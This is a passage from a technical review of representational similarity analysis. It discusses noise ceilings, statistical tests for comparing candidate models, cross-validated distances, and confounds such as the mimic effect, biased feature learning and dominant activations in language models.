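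A high seed ceiling does not guarantee that a finding will replicate. The grammaticality models had more reproducible RDMs than the next-word models, but their maps of where in the brain the model matched human responses correlated at only 0.11 to 0.13 between seeds, compared with about 0.86 for the next-word models. The geometry that the grammaticality models share across seeds may have little to do with the brain, in which case any match depends on the part that varies. Researchers who want to claim that a network resembles the brain should therefore repeat the whole comparison with several seeds.

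A small spread of scores between seeds does not establish a noise ceiling, because networks trained from different seeds could all miss the same part of the brain's geometry. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) trained image networks with different learning rules, using five seeds for each. In early visual areas, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.001 to 0.006, while the untrained network scored 0.031 higher than the conventionally trained one in V1. The V1 ranking therefore does not depend on the choice of seed.

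The choice of similarity measure affects comparisons between seeds, as it does comparisons between subjects. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared two copies of BERT trained from different seeds and used the average distance between such copies as a reference line. By CKA, layer 7 of one copy was closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. By projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, changing the seed could produce a larger distance than even a large change in depth. Raw CKA values also need a baseline. *Analyzing the Representational Geometry of Acoustic Word Embeddings* (2023) reports mean CKA values above 0.87 between copies of some speech networks, but in the earlier four-stimulus example, a target with no category structure reached 0.87.

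### When retraining costs too much

Few researchers can train a large language model ten times. Using checkpoints from a single run takes much less compute, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) offers some support for doing so. It trained 10 one-billion-parameter language models with different seeds and 10 with different data orders. Benchmark scores that varied more between seeds or data orders also varied more between checkpoints, with correlations of 0.9 or higher.

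That result concerns benchmark scores, though, and shows that the two kinds of variation rise and fall together, not that they are equally large. For RDMs, there is evidence that they differ in size. Mehrer and colleagues found that from about epoch 50 of 350, each copy of their network kept a fairly stable geometry that differed from those of the other copies. Checkpoints from one run share that run's peculiarities, so their RDMs correlate more strongly than RDMs from separate runs. A ceiling based on checkpoints is therefore too high for a claim about the training method, and a target that captures everything the seeds share would seem to fall short.

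Paraphrases and templates need no training. For example, researchers could get a ceiling from the earlier design with four carrier sentences per number by computing one RDM per sentence and correlating each with the mean of the other three. They should then score the target on the single-sentence RDMs too. If the single-sentence RDMs correlate with each other at 0.6, the true ceiling is 0.77 for one sentence but 0.93 for the mean of all four RDMs, so a score from the averaged data would look too high against the single-sentence ceiling.

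Templates can share artefacts, just as subjects can. If every carrier sentence puts the number last, or if the tokenizer splits long numbers into more pieces in every template, the resulting structure will appear in every RDM and raise the ceiling. Yang and colleagues guarded against such effects in their brain analysis by adding sentence length and the RDM of an untrained model as predictors.

Testing one network with one template is enough to tell which of several targets best fits that network on those inputs, but not how much of the remaining mismatch would recur with another seed or wording. A score of 0.6 could therefore mean that the hypothesis has captured everything general about the geometry, or that it has missed a large part of it.

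## How often the better-scoring target is the true one

A researcher can't determine from a noise ceiling whether the higher-scoring target is the true one. Suppose a logarithmic target for numbers scores 0.42 in some layer and a linear target scores 0.38. The researcher would need different tests to find out whether the logarithmic target has any relation to the layer's geometry, whether it really fits better than the linear one, and whether it would still score higher with other numbers or in another network.

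| Question | Test | What a significant result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target related to the data? | Shuffle the stimulus labels | Some relation between the target and the data |
| Does it beat a rival in other subjects? | Compare the two scores within each subject, or resample subjects | The ranking, for these stimuli only |
| Does it beat a rival on other stimuli? | Resample stimuli | The ranking, for these subjects only |
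| Does it beat a rival on both? | Resample subjects and stimuli | The ranking, for new subjects and new stimuli |

For artificial networks, random seeds or prompt templates can take the place of subjects, as they did for the noise ceiling.

### Shuffling the stimulus labels

In a permutation test, the researcher randomly shuffles the stimulus labels of one RDM, which reorders its rows and columns together, and recomputes the score. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled orderings that score at least as high as the real one. If the target were unrelated to the data, the real ordering would be no more likely to score high than a random one.

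This test can't reach significance with very few stimuli. There are only three ways to divide the four invented words into two pairs, so even the highest of the three scores, the size target's 0.87, has a p-value of 0.33.

With more stimuli, the test is easy to pass. Eight evenly spaced items on a line can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and the split down the middle scores highest, so its p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. But evenly spaced items have no category boundary, so it would be a mistake to infer one from this significant result.

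Schütt and colleagues call this kind of inference the single-model-significance fallacy. RDMs tend to correlate positively even when the representations are very different, because nearly all representations place physically near-identical stimuli close together. A significant correlation therefore mainly shows that the target and the measured system share some information about the stimuli.

Researchers can't use label shuffling to decide between two targets either. Shuffling simulates the case where neither target is related to the data, but researchers usually want to compare two targets that are both partly right.

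### Fewer data points than pairs

Forty stimuli form 780 pairs, but the 780 pairwise distances are not independent, because replacing one stimulus changes 39 of them. Standard software will still compute a p-value as if they were independent.

An extreme case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a layer represents each of 40 words along its own direction, at right angles to all the others, but represents some words more strongly than others. The squared distance between two words is then the sum of their squared lengths:

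d(i, j) = aᵢ + aⱼ

If the target is the RDM of another network that does the same, with squared lengths bᵢ, the Pearson correlation between the two RDMs equals the correlation between a and b across the 40 words. In each RDM, 40 squared lengths determine all 780 distances.

If a and b are unrelated, the score typically differs from zero by about 1/√39 = 0.16. The formula for 780 independent points gives 1/√779 = 0.036. By that formula, a score of 0.10 would seem highly significant (p = 0.005), although chance alone often produces one that large. Most real RDMs probably fall between this case and full independence.

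Shuffling the stimulus labels avoids the problem because it moves whole rows and columns, which preserves the dependence among distances. Shuffling the 780 entries individually would reintroduce the error.

### Resampling subjects and stimuli

The simplest way to compare two targets is to run a paired t-test on their scores across subjects. This tests whether the ranking would hold for new subjects who see the same stimuli, but not whether it would hold for new stimuli, although most claims are about stimuli in general.

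Schütt and colleagues constructed two models that predicted the true distances equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then drew a smaller set of stimuli for each simulated experiment. Tests that accounted only for variation between subjects should have found a difference between the models in 5% of experiments, but with 40 subjects they found one in up to 60%. The error rate grew with the number of subjects because one model will nearly always fit a particular set of stimuli slightly better, and more subjects make that accidental advantage easier to detect.

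When a network's activations are fixed, even a tiny difference between two targets' scores is exact for the stimuli used, but it may not hold for other stimuli.

Researchers can use a bootstrap to estimate how much the scores depend on the choice of stimuli. With 40 stimuli, for example, they draw 40 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They build the measured RDM and both target RDMs for this sample, record the difference between the two targets' scores, and repeat this many times. The spread of the differences estimates how much the result would vary across experiments with new stimuli.

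A sample of 40 stimuli contains on average about 20 pairs in which both members are the same stimulus. Schütt and colleagues leave these pairs out because their distance is zero in the data and in every target, so including them would raise all the scores.

Resampling the stimuli is unnecessary when they already include everything the claim covers, as in Schütt and colleagues' example of a study of finger movements that tested all five fingers. The bootstrap also assumes that the stimuli are a random sample from a population. A researcher who picks 16 numbers because they straddle a supposed category boundary can't use it to generalise to numbers in general.

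### Why resampling both at once overstates the variance

To generalise to new subjects and new stimuli together, a researcher can resample both in each round. Schütt and colleagues showed that the resulting variance is too large. Repeated experiments vary for three reasons: the choice of subjects, the choice of stimuli, and noise specific to each combination of subject and stimulus. The true variance contains each part once. The naive two-factor bootstrap estimates

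V(subjects) + V(stimuli) + 3 × V(noise)

Noise enters three times because resampling subjects changes which noise is in the sample, resampling stimuli does so too, and doing both at once adds a further share. The correction uses the two simpler bootstraps, each of which includes the noise once:

corrected variance = 2 × (subject bootstrap + stimulus bootstrap) − two-factor bootstrap

For example, let the variances be 1 for subjects, 4 for stimuli and 2 for noise, for a true total of 7. The subject bootstrap gives 3, the stimulus bootstrap gives 6, and the naive two-factor bootstrap gives 11. The corrected value is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. Without the correction, the standard error would be 25% too large, and the researcher would miss real differences between targets. (With few subjects or stimuli, the exact formula has additional small-sample factors.)

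When a target has fitted weights, the researcher has to refit and cross-validate it within every bootstrap sample. The random split into training and test stimuli adds extra variance. Two random splits per sample are enough to estimate this variance and subtract it.

### Tests with a known answer

Schütt and colleagues checked these methods on data for which they knew the true model. In their largest set of simulations, they turned the activations of one AlexNet layer into artificial brain scans. Each simulated voxel averaged nearby units with random weights, and they added a realistic delay and noise. They then tested whether RSA could identify the true layer among 12 of the network's processing steps.

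At the 5% level, without correction for multiple comparisons, a wrong layer significantly beat the true one in 1.5% of cases. With the corrected two-factor bootstrap, the figure was 0.3%. Schütt and colleagues note that the rate would be higher if the competing models were more alike. The uncertainty estimates were accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli.

They also resampled real recordings, with brain areas in place of models:

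- **Brain scans.** Five people had seen 50 images 35 times each. RSA could tell visual areas apart by their RDMs given about 30 stimuli and 16 scanning runs. Five people are too few to resample, so this test covered only new stimuli.
- **Calcium imaging**, which records the activity of individual neurons through a fluorescent signal. The data came from six visual areas in 91 mice. The corrected bootstrap estimated the variance accurately with 40 stimuli, while the naive version substantially overestimated it.

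More data of any kind made the models easier to distinguish, but adding more of the largest source of variation helped most. In the AlexNet simulations, the results varied more between stimuli than between subjects, so adding stimuli helped more than adding subjects.

A bootstrap does not protect against an error that affects every sample. When Schütt and colleagues analysed the simulated scans with fixed targets that ignored the averaging within voxels, they systematically picked the wrong layer in some analyses. More subjects or stimuli would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. RSA could recover the true layer when the targets had a few adjustable settings for the averaging.

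### When distances need cross-validation

Uneven noise is another systematic error that can create a false winner. Let δ be the true difference between two activity patterns, and let e₁ and e₂ be the noise in that difference in two separate runs. The squared distance within one run is

(δ + e₁) · (δ + e₁) = ‖δ‖² + 2(δ · e₁) + ‖e₁‖²

The last term is never negative, so noise inflates the distance. Multiplying the differences from separate runs gives

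(δ + e₁) · (δ + e₂) = ‖δ‖² + δ · e₁ + δ · e₂ + e₁ · e₂

Each noise term now averages to zero, so the estimate is correct on average, although individual estimates can be negative. The most common version is the crossnobis estimator, short for cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. It averages this product over all pairs of different runs and corrects for noise that is stronger in some voxels or shared between them.

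Inflation distorts the scores most when it differs between pairs. Suppose a region responds to none of 32 images, 16 of animals and 16 of tools, and the researcher has 20 usable repetitions of each animal image but only 10 of each tool image. With 100 voxels and a noise variance of 1 per repetition, the expected squared distances are 10 between two animals, 15 between an animal and a tool, and 20 between two tools. The target in which only the animals cluster would score about 0.7 and easily pass a permutation test, even though the data are pure noise. Crossnobis distances would average zero for every pair.

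Researchers therefore need cross-validated distances when the data are noisy and any of the following holds:

- some stimuli have fewer repetitions or noisier responses than others;
- noise carries over between particular stimuli, for example because of their order;
- the comparator or the hypothesis uses the zero point.

For a single network with fixed activations, ordinary distances are exact. But if the researcher treats the carrier sentence around a number as noise, they can multiply the difference between two numbers' activations in one carrier sentence by the same difference in another. The result estimates how far apart the two numbers are regardless of the sentence around them.

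### RSA against regression

When each stimulus has just one response, such as a reaction time, a researcher can regress the response directly on the features instead of computing distances. In *Is Representational Similarity Analysis Reliable?*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared this regression with representational similarity analysis and concluded that regression was more accurate regardless of sample size, noise, number of features or correlations between features. Their 2026 revision no longer supports that conclusion.

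The simulations in the first version tested whether a method gave a higher score to data with slightly stronger effects (coefficients of 0.5 instead of 0.4). This measures sensitivity to the strength of a relationship, which is different from the ability to choose between rival explanations of the same data. Gao and colleagues tested the two separately in the revision. Regression was still better at detecting the stronger effect when the response was a weighted sum of the features, by 80.7% to 67.3%.

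To test how often each method chose the true model over a rival, the simulations used 200 stimuli with 20 features, ten of which influenced the response. The rival model had wrong features in place of five of those ten. The response either was a weighted sum of the features or depended on them through a representational geometry, with a linear or S-shaped (sigmoid) final step. RSA used correlation distance for the features. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulations in which each method chose the true model; guessing would give 50%.

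| How the response arose | Regression | RSA, Pearson | RSA, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 94.2 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| Geometry, linear step | 97.1 | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| Geometry, sigmoid step | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

In the first row, regression's lead over Spearman was significant, but its lead over Pearson was not. In the last row, both versions of RSA were significantly better than regression. Each method did best on data that resembled its own assumptions, and the first version had simulated only weighted sums. The middle row shows no significant difference, but its scores are close to 100%. With 100 stimuli instead of 200, RSA with Pearson led 95.6% to 87.3%.

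The choice of distance mattered at least as much as the choice of method. With Euclidean distance, RSA with Pearson fell to 83.4% in the sigmoid case.

RSA was also sensitive to features that had no effect on the response. When Gao and colleagues raised the correlation among the ten irrelevant features from 0.2 to 0.8, RSA with Pearson fell from 91.6% to 76.1% for weighted sums, while regression barely changed (94.2% to 93.8%). Regression can give irrelevant features a weight near zero, but a fixed target includes them all. Ten strongly correlated features also act almost like one feature counted ten times. With squared Euclidean distances, for example, the higher correlation would raise their share of the variation in the target from about half to over 80%. Both the true model and its rival contain these features, so the two models' targets become harder to tell apart.

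Adding irrelevant features doesn't always hurt. With 40 more that were independent of one another, RSA rose to 98.5% and regression fell to 90.0%.

Gao and colleagues also compared the methods on real reaction times for 4,026 English words. With every method, a model based on word frequency scored better than one based on emotional tone, as earlier research would suggest. In random samples of 50 words, the frequency model scored better 99.0% of the time with regression and 98.2% with RSA using Euclidean distance, but only 72.8% with RSA using correlation distance. A likely reason is that correlation distance removes the overall level of a word's nine frequency measures, and that level distinguishes common words from rare ones.

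### Encoding models and pattern component modelling

With many voxels or units, researchers have two main alternatives to RSA. An encoding model predicts each unit's responses as a weighted sum of features, with separate weights for each unit. Pattern component modelling (PCM) fits no such weights. It treats a unit's responses across all the stimuli as a random draw from a normal distribution with covariance

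sG + σ²I

where G is the table of inner products that the hypothesis predicts for the stimuli, s is the strength of the signal, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The researcher then calculates how probable the measured responses are under each hypothesis.

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte showed that all three methods test the same kind of hypothesis, because G also determines the squared distances in RSA and the spread of responses that an encoding model expects. For encoding models, this holds only with a penalty on large weights. Without one, the model tests whether the responses are some combination of the features. Once the number of independent features reaches the number of stimuli minus one, every model makes the same predictions. In their simulations, accuracy in choosing between models then fell to chance.

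With suitable settings, PCM, RSA and encoding models performed almost equally well. PCM identified the true model 1.5 to 3.0 percentage points more often than the best form of RSA, which accounts for the dependence between distances, and 0.9 to 2.0 points more often than encoding models. The simulated data met all of PCM's assumptions, so these were the best conditions for PCM.

Gao and colleagues' results depended more on the noise. They simulated responses in 121 voxels over three runs, and their rival model had only one wrong feature. The table again gives the percentage of correct choices with 200 stimuli, and all the RSA columns use Pearson's correlation.

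| Noise in neighbouring voxels | Regression | PCM | RSA, correlation distance | RSA, squared Euclidean | RSA, crossnobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 92.3 | 94.7 | 91.4 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Correlated | 86.5 | 98.4 | 88.2 | 59.8 | 66.5 |

PCM used an estimate of the noise correlations, while regression and correlation-distance RSA did not, which probably explains much of PCM's lead in the second row. Crossnobis also used that estimate and did better than squared Euclidean distance when the noise was correlated. But both did much worse than correlation distance, so an unbiased distance does not necessarily separate two targets best.

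The choice between methods can therefore depend on what else the researcher needs. Encoding models show where in the brain each feature matters. RSA produces distances that a researcher can inspect and plot. PCM is the most powerful if its assumptions hold, but the researcher has to model the noise explicitly.

None of the three can identify one feature set as correct. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte point out that infinitely many feature sets produce the same G, so a better score supports a geometry but not the particular features used to describe it.

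### A better fit can make the choice harder

Fitting feature weights usually raises both a target's score and its rival's. In the low-noise simulations by Gao and colleagues, fitting raised the true model's correlation with held-out data from 0.367 to 0.616, and the rival's from 0.333 to 0.585. The gap shrank slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031.

With more noise, fixed RSA was correct 75.0% of the time and reweighted RSA 72.2%. When the noise was correlated between voxels, the figures were 72.8% and 67.6%, a significant difference. Fixed RSA scored higher in the previous table, probably because both versions here used only the pairs within each of five test sets, about a fifth of all pairs.

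In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) found that even with an enormous dataset, the best-scoring network may not be the one that generated the data. They fitted a full linear transformation of each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices from a task in which people see three photographs and pick the odd one out. They then used each fitted network in turn to simulate new choices that were as variable as the real ones. Finally, they fitted all 20 networks to the simulated choices from scratch and checked whether the network that had produced those choices predicted held-out ones best.

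The network that had produced the data scored best less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated choices. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time. The errors were systematic, with some networks tending to score best on data that others had produced. Avitan and Golan traced these errors mainly to how the fitted transformation changed each network's geometry and to the number of dimensions the network effectively used after fitting.

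*Measuring the Measures* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It compared how well similarity measures separate families of networks, and measures that allowed less fitting generally separated them better. But it assumes that networks from the same family should be more alike, which isn't necessarily true.

Some flexibility is still useful. It helped in the simulated scans with unknown voxel averaging, but the few adjustable settings there described the measurement rather than the hypothesis.

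Nearly all these success rates come from simulations in which the true model was one of the candidates. A handwritten target is rarely exactly true, so in practice researchers are often asking which of several wrong targets is closest. Avitan and Golan describe an earlier study by Han and colleagues in which CKA ranked the true network architecture highest when it was among the candidates. When Han and colleagues removed it, CKA scores did not reliably show whether the data came from a convolutional network or a transformer, two very different designs. A researcher whose best target falls well short of the noise ceiling should therefore be cautious in interpreting its lead over the others.

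## High scores that come from the wrong feature

A target can fit better than the alternatives on new subjects and new stimuli, and score close to the noise ceiling, even though it is based on a feature that the system does not compute. This can happen because two features vary together in the stimuli, or because the network represents one of the features it uses so strongly that the distances reflect little else.

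### Features that vary together

A network that encodes only how familiar animals are can still correlate well with a target built from differences in size rank. Suppose the network spaces eight animals evenly by familiarity rank, and familiarity follows size except that neighbours swap places, so the familiarity ranks in order of size are 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7. The target then has a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the network's distances. For eight other animals, whose familiarity ranks in order of size are 2, 8, 1, 5, 4, 7, 3, 6, the correlation is −0.07.

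Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) name two effects in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. The "mimic effect" occurs when systems that use different features have similar geometries because the features covary in the stimuli. The "modulation effect" is the change in score when the stimuli change but the systems don't. In their example, one system responds to how shiny objects are and another responds to their overall shape. The two systems' geometries match closely if the shiny objects in the set, such as balloons and light bulbs, are also similar in shape.

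A mimic effect requires that both features predict the category and that the distances between categories are similar for both. Dujmović and colleagues call this a second-order confound, and it has stricter requirements than the ordinary confounds in decoding studies.

The objection is older than RSA. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, traces it to a 1990s dispute between Paul Churchland and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore. In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, one person represents a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another represents it as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but that position means something different in each.

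### From two formulas to a single pixel

Dujmović and colleagues demonstrated the two effects in four simulations. The simplest uses two formulas for the similarity of two points in a plane, and no neural networks. One formula depends on the Euclidean distance between the points, and the other on the angle between them as seen from the origin. The researchers drew 100 points in two clusters and compared the similarity tables the formulas produced.

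The clusters were centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1) in one dataset and on (1, 1) and (8, 8) in the other. The centres are 9.9 apart in both datasets, but their cosine similarity is 0.25 in the first and exactly 1 in the second, where both lie in the same direction from the origin. The two tables therefore correlated strongly for the first dataset and weakly for the second, although the formulas were the same.

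In the other three simulations, the researchers added a small mark to every image, in a position that depended on the image's category. They then trained copies of the image classifier VGG-16 on the marked images. The copies learned to rely entirely on the mark, classifying marked images almost perfectly and unmarked ones at about chance. The researchers compared these copies with a system that had never used the marks.

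| System compared | Images | Mark | How the researchers chose its positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 trained on ordinary images | Ten categories of small photographs (CIFAR-10) | One pixel | To match the distances between categories in the ordinary network |
| Inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two monkeys | 3,200 images in eight categories | A patch of 5 × 5 pixels | To match the distances between categories in the monkeys' IT |
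| Human IT | 92 test images in six categories | One pixel | By hand, to follow a tree of categories |

In the first comparison, an algorithm moved the ten pixel positions until the distances between them had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the ordinary network's category distances. The pixel-reading networks then scored about as high against the ordinary network as two ordinary networks score against each other. The scores were much lower when the distances between positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the category distances, and they were also low whenever the test images had no marks.

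The choice of images probably helped raise the scores. The researchers scored the networks on only 50 images, five per category, chosen because the ordinary network's responses to them were closest to the category average. This reduces variation within categories, where the two kinds of network would differ most.

In the monkey comparison, the patch-reading networks matched IT about as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs (p = 0.38 for the difference). These scores came from distances between category averages. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* reports that the patch-reading networks scored higher than the ordinary network when all 3,200 images were kept separate.

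The human comparison needed no fitting to brain data. The researchers placed the pixels for animate categories close together and far from those for inanimate ones, with face pixels closer to each other than to body pixels. Averaged over five such layouts, the pixel-readers again matched IT about as well as an ordinary network did (p = 0.65). With pixels in random positions, they scored significantly lower. Many real properties may follow the same category hierarchy. Dogs and cats, for example, are likely to be more alike in shape, colour and texture than either is to a ship.

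### Do these confounds explain the match between networks and brains?

Dujmović and colleagues apply their results to a long-running disagreement about vision. RSA studies have found that image classifiers and primate IT arrange photographs in similar ways, and some researchers inferred that the two process images similarly. But behavioural experiments often find large differences between people and the same networks. Both findings could be correct if the networks and the brain use different features that produce similar distances between the photographs.

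The simulations show that a high score could come from the wrong feature, but not that this has happened. The networks saw images with marks, while the monkeys and people had seen them without marks. On unmarked images, the networks that relied on the marks scored low against the brain data. An ordinary RSA study shows both systems the same images, so the confounding feature would have to be in the photographs already. Of the three network simulations, only the one that compared two networks avoids the problem of mismatched images, because the ordinary network ignored the marks.

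The researchers write that mistaken inferences from RSA are "not just possible but also probable". Their results cannot be used to estimate how probable, and they say elsewhere that they cannot tell whether such confounds drive the results of existing studies.

The modulation effect has more direct support. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* found that the match between networks and brains depends on the images. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) compared image networks with one another. Restricting the images to dog breeds removed the differences between broad categories and exposed mismatches between networks that those differences had hidden. Two networks can therefore both separate dogs from cars but differ in how they represent almost everything else.

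The same Bristol group has also criticized neural networks more broadly as models of vision. Several of RSA's developers, including Kriegeskorte and Heiko Schütt, replied in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). They argue that one network's failure refutes only that network, and that the field progresses by comparing many. They reject the contrast between benchmarks and controlled experiments, because both test predictions. But they concede that studies with large numbers of natural images "risk inconclusive results because they are not designed to adjudicate among alternative computational mechanisms".

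The reply does not discuss the mimic effect. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues respond that few commentators even mention confounds, and they are right to complain. Comparing many networks helps only if the stimuli separate them, and adding more networks does not separate features that covary in the images. But Golan and colleagues and Dujmović and colleagues all recommend comparing models on stimuli for which the models make conflicting predictions, so the two sides largely agree on what a better experiment would look like. They disagree about how much the existing scores are worth, which depends on confounds that nobody has yet identified. Benchmarks still use such scores to rank models of vision, as Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) note in *Only Brains Align with Brains*.

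RSA's proponents could also reply that a representation is its geometry, so two systems with the same distances between stimuli represent them alike by definition. Under this definition the high score is correct, but only for the stimuli tested, since the geometries may differ on others. The definition also leaves unanswered what many researchers want to know, such as whether the system responds to shape or to shininess.

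Dujmović and colleagues regard RSA with targets written from a theory as a useful way to compare hypotheses, because each target's assumptions are explicit. The mimic effect can still occur with these targets, as the size target shows, but the researcher can write a second target for familiarity and see, before collecting any data, that the two correlate at 0.71. When the target is another network's RDM, nobody has a list of the features that might be responsible for a high score.

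### Features that a network learns equally well

Even if no two features covary in the stimuli, the distances can misrepresent what a network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output several independent features of each input and measured how strongly the networks represented each one.

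In the basic experiment, a four-layer network was trained to output two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even, which no weighted sum of the inputs can reveal. After training, the network output both features perfectly on new inputs.

The researchers then looked at the last layer before the output, where the network's remaining task for both features is a simple yes-or-no classification. They calculated how much of the variance in the activations each feature's value could predict. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures as over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

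Learning order accounts for part of the gap. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, but the variance this feature explains keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is learning the hard one. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The rest of the gap seems to come from the many ways in which a network can compute a hard feature. For instance, it may represent particular combinations of the four inputs instead of just whether their sum is odd. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted the variance explained by every combination of those inputs. They could do this analysis only because they knew which inputs mattered.

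Other properties also affect how strongly a network represents a feature:

- Features that were present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.
- In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, features that the network had to report earlier in its output usually explained more variance near the output.
- In transformers trained on English sentences, the identity of a noun explained much more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural, probably because a noun's identity can take more values.

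The bias sometimes favours the harder feature. Convolutional networks trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape represented colour, the easiest feature, most strongly. ResNets, which have shortcut connections between layers, represented shape most strongly, although they too learned shape last. With the training method Adam and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the small networks also represented the hard feature slightly more strongly. A researcher therefore can't correct a score by assuming that simple features are always overrepresented.

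### Why the easy feature's target wins

The shares of variance translate directly into distances. Suppose that each feature is present in half the stimuli and that a feature explains a share v of the total variance T. Pairs of stimuli that agree on the feature then have an average squared distance of 2T(1 − v), and pairs that differ on it have an average of 2T(1 + v). With shares of exactly 50% and 5%, this gives:

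| | Easy feature | Hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 50% | 5% |
| Average squared distance, same value | 1.0 T | 1.9 T |
| Average squared distance, different value | 3.0 T | 2.1 T |

Pairs that differ on the easy feature are three times as far apart as pairs that share it, while pairs that differ on the hard feature are only about 11% farther apart than pairs that share it.

If there are many stimuli and the remaining variance is spread thinly over many directions, a binary target for the easy feature would have a Pearson correlation of nearly 1 with the squared distances, while a target for the hard feature would score only about 0.10. A target that gives both features equal weight would score 0.77, so the target for the easy feature alone would score higher, as colour did in the example with weights of 3 and 1. The easy feature explains ten times as much variance as the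 hard one in the activations, but a hundred times as much in the distances, because the share of variance that a target explains is the square of its correlation.

Adding the hard feature with the correct weight would raise the score by less than 0.01, which a researcher would probably miss in noisy data. In a network with fixed activations, a regression on both targets could still recover the small weight if the researcher had thought to include the hard feature.

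This does not mean that the network uses the hard feature less. By shifting the activations along the direction that separates a feature's two values, Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every test input without changing any of its answers about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because its two values lie closer together.

### Networks that compute the same thing and look different

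The imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues trained five networks on each of many pairs of features and compared all of them using Euclidean distances and Pearson's correlation. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features could appear less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features, even though networks that computed the same features should have been the most similar. Cosine distance gave similar results.

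In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues compare a network trained on both an easy and a hard task with networks trained on only one. The two-task network looks very similar to the networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. The hard-task networks don't look particularly similar even to one another. A researcher who used an easy-task network as the target for the two-task network would get a high score and might conclude that both do the same thing, even though the target can't do the hard task.

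This result also makes the noise ceiling harder to interpret. When each network learned several tasks, the networks trained on hard tasks matched those trained on easy tasks better than they matched each other. A ceiling computed from the agreement between the hard-task networks would therefore be lower than the score of an easy-task network, which can't do the hard tasks. The differences that the calculation treats as noise include the features that solve the hard tasks.

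The same could happen with brains, but the evidence is indirect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks with very different designs match brain data about equally well because simple features dominate all of them. They leave open whether brains have a similar imbalance, since brains probably learn by different rules and have to save energy. Their experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, which let them know every feature the network had to compute.

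### A few dominant dimensions in language models

In language models, a few units can dominate the distances even if they distinguish little that matters to the task. Cosine similarity adds up one term per unit, so a unit with very large activations contributes a very large term. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel reported in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) that one to three units often dominated this sum in models such as GPT-2 and BERT, and that these were not the units that mattered most to the models' behaviour.

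Suppose a layer has 768 independent units. Activations in 767 of them vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while those in the last unit vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Two unrelated words then have an average cosine similarity of about 0.92, almost entirely because of the last unit. That unit contributes only 12% of the average squared Euclidean distance, but if all activations are normally distributed, it causes 93% of the variation in that distance across word pairs. For cosine distance, it causes close to 90%. Pearson's correlation depends on this variation, so the score would mostly reflect whatever the last unit encodes.

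A large activation that is the same for every stimulus does much less harm. Adding a third unit with a constant value of 100 to the layer with the four invented words would make all cosine similarities nearly 1. The small differences that remain would be almost exactly proportional to the squared Euclidean distances, and the size target's score would rise from 0.29 to 0.83. A high average cosine similarity therefore doesn't by itself show that RSA will fail.

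Newer models have this problem too. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that a few activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. They stay roughly constant whatever the input, and the models perform badly without them. They often occur at the first token of a text (a token is a word or part of one), which can mislead researchers who average over tokens. If the first token has an activation of 1,000 in some unit and the others have almost none, the average is 100 for a sentence of ten tokens and 50 for one of twenty. The unit's average then encodes sentence length, and a target that correlates with length will score well. Leaving out the first token avoids this particular problem.

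The usual remedy for dominant units is to standardise each unit by subtracting its mean across many inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this corrected the problem in their models. In the example with 768 units, the last unit would then have no more influence than any other.

Standardising can remove meaningful differences in how much units vary. In the layer with the four words, one unit separates sizes by 4 and the other separates categories by 3. The table gives Pearson scores with squared Euclidean distances for this layer and for the rotated version described earlier, in which each unit mixes size and category.

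| | Size target | Category target |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Original units, standardised | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rotated units | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Rotated units, standardised | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Standardising the original units removes the evidence that the layer separates sizes more than categories. Standardising the rotated layer's units changes almost nothing. Standardised distances depend on how features are divided among units, unlike ordinary Euclidean distances.

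For the same reason, standardising would probably not fix the imbalance between easy and hard features. In the network with the split of over 50% to 5%, most units respond to the easy feature, and even those that carry information about the hard feature tend to respond more to the easy one. Giving all units the same variance does not change which feature each unit responds to more.

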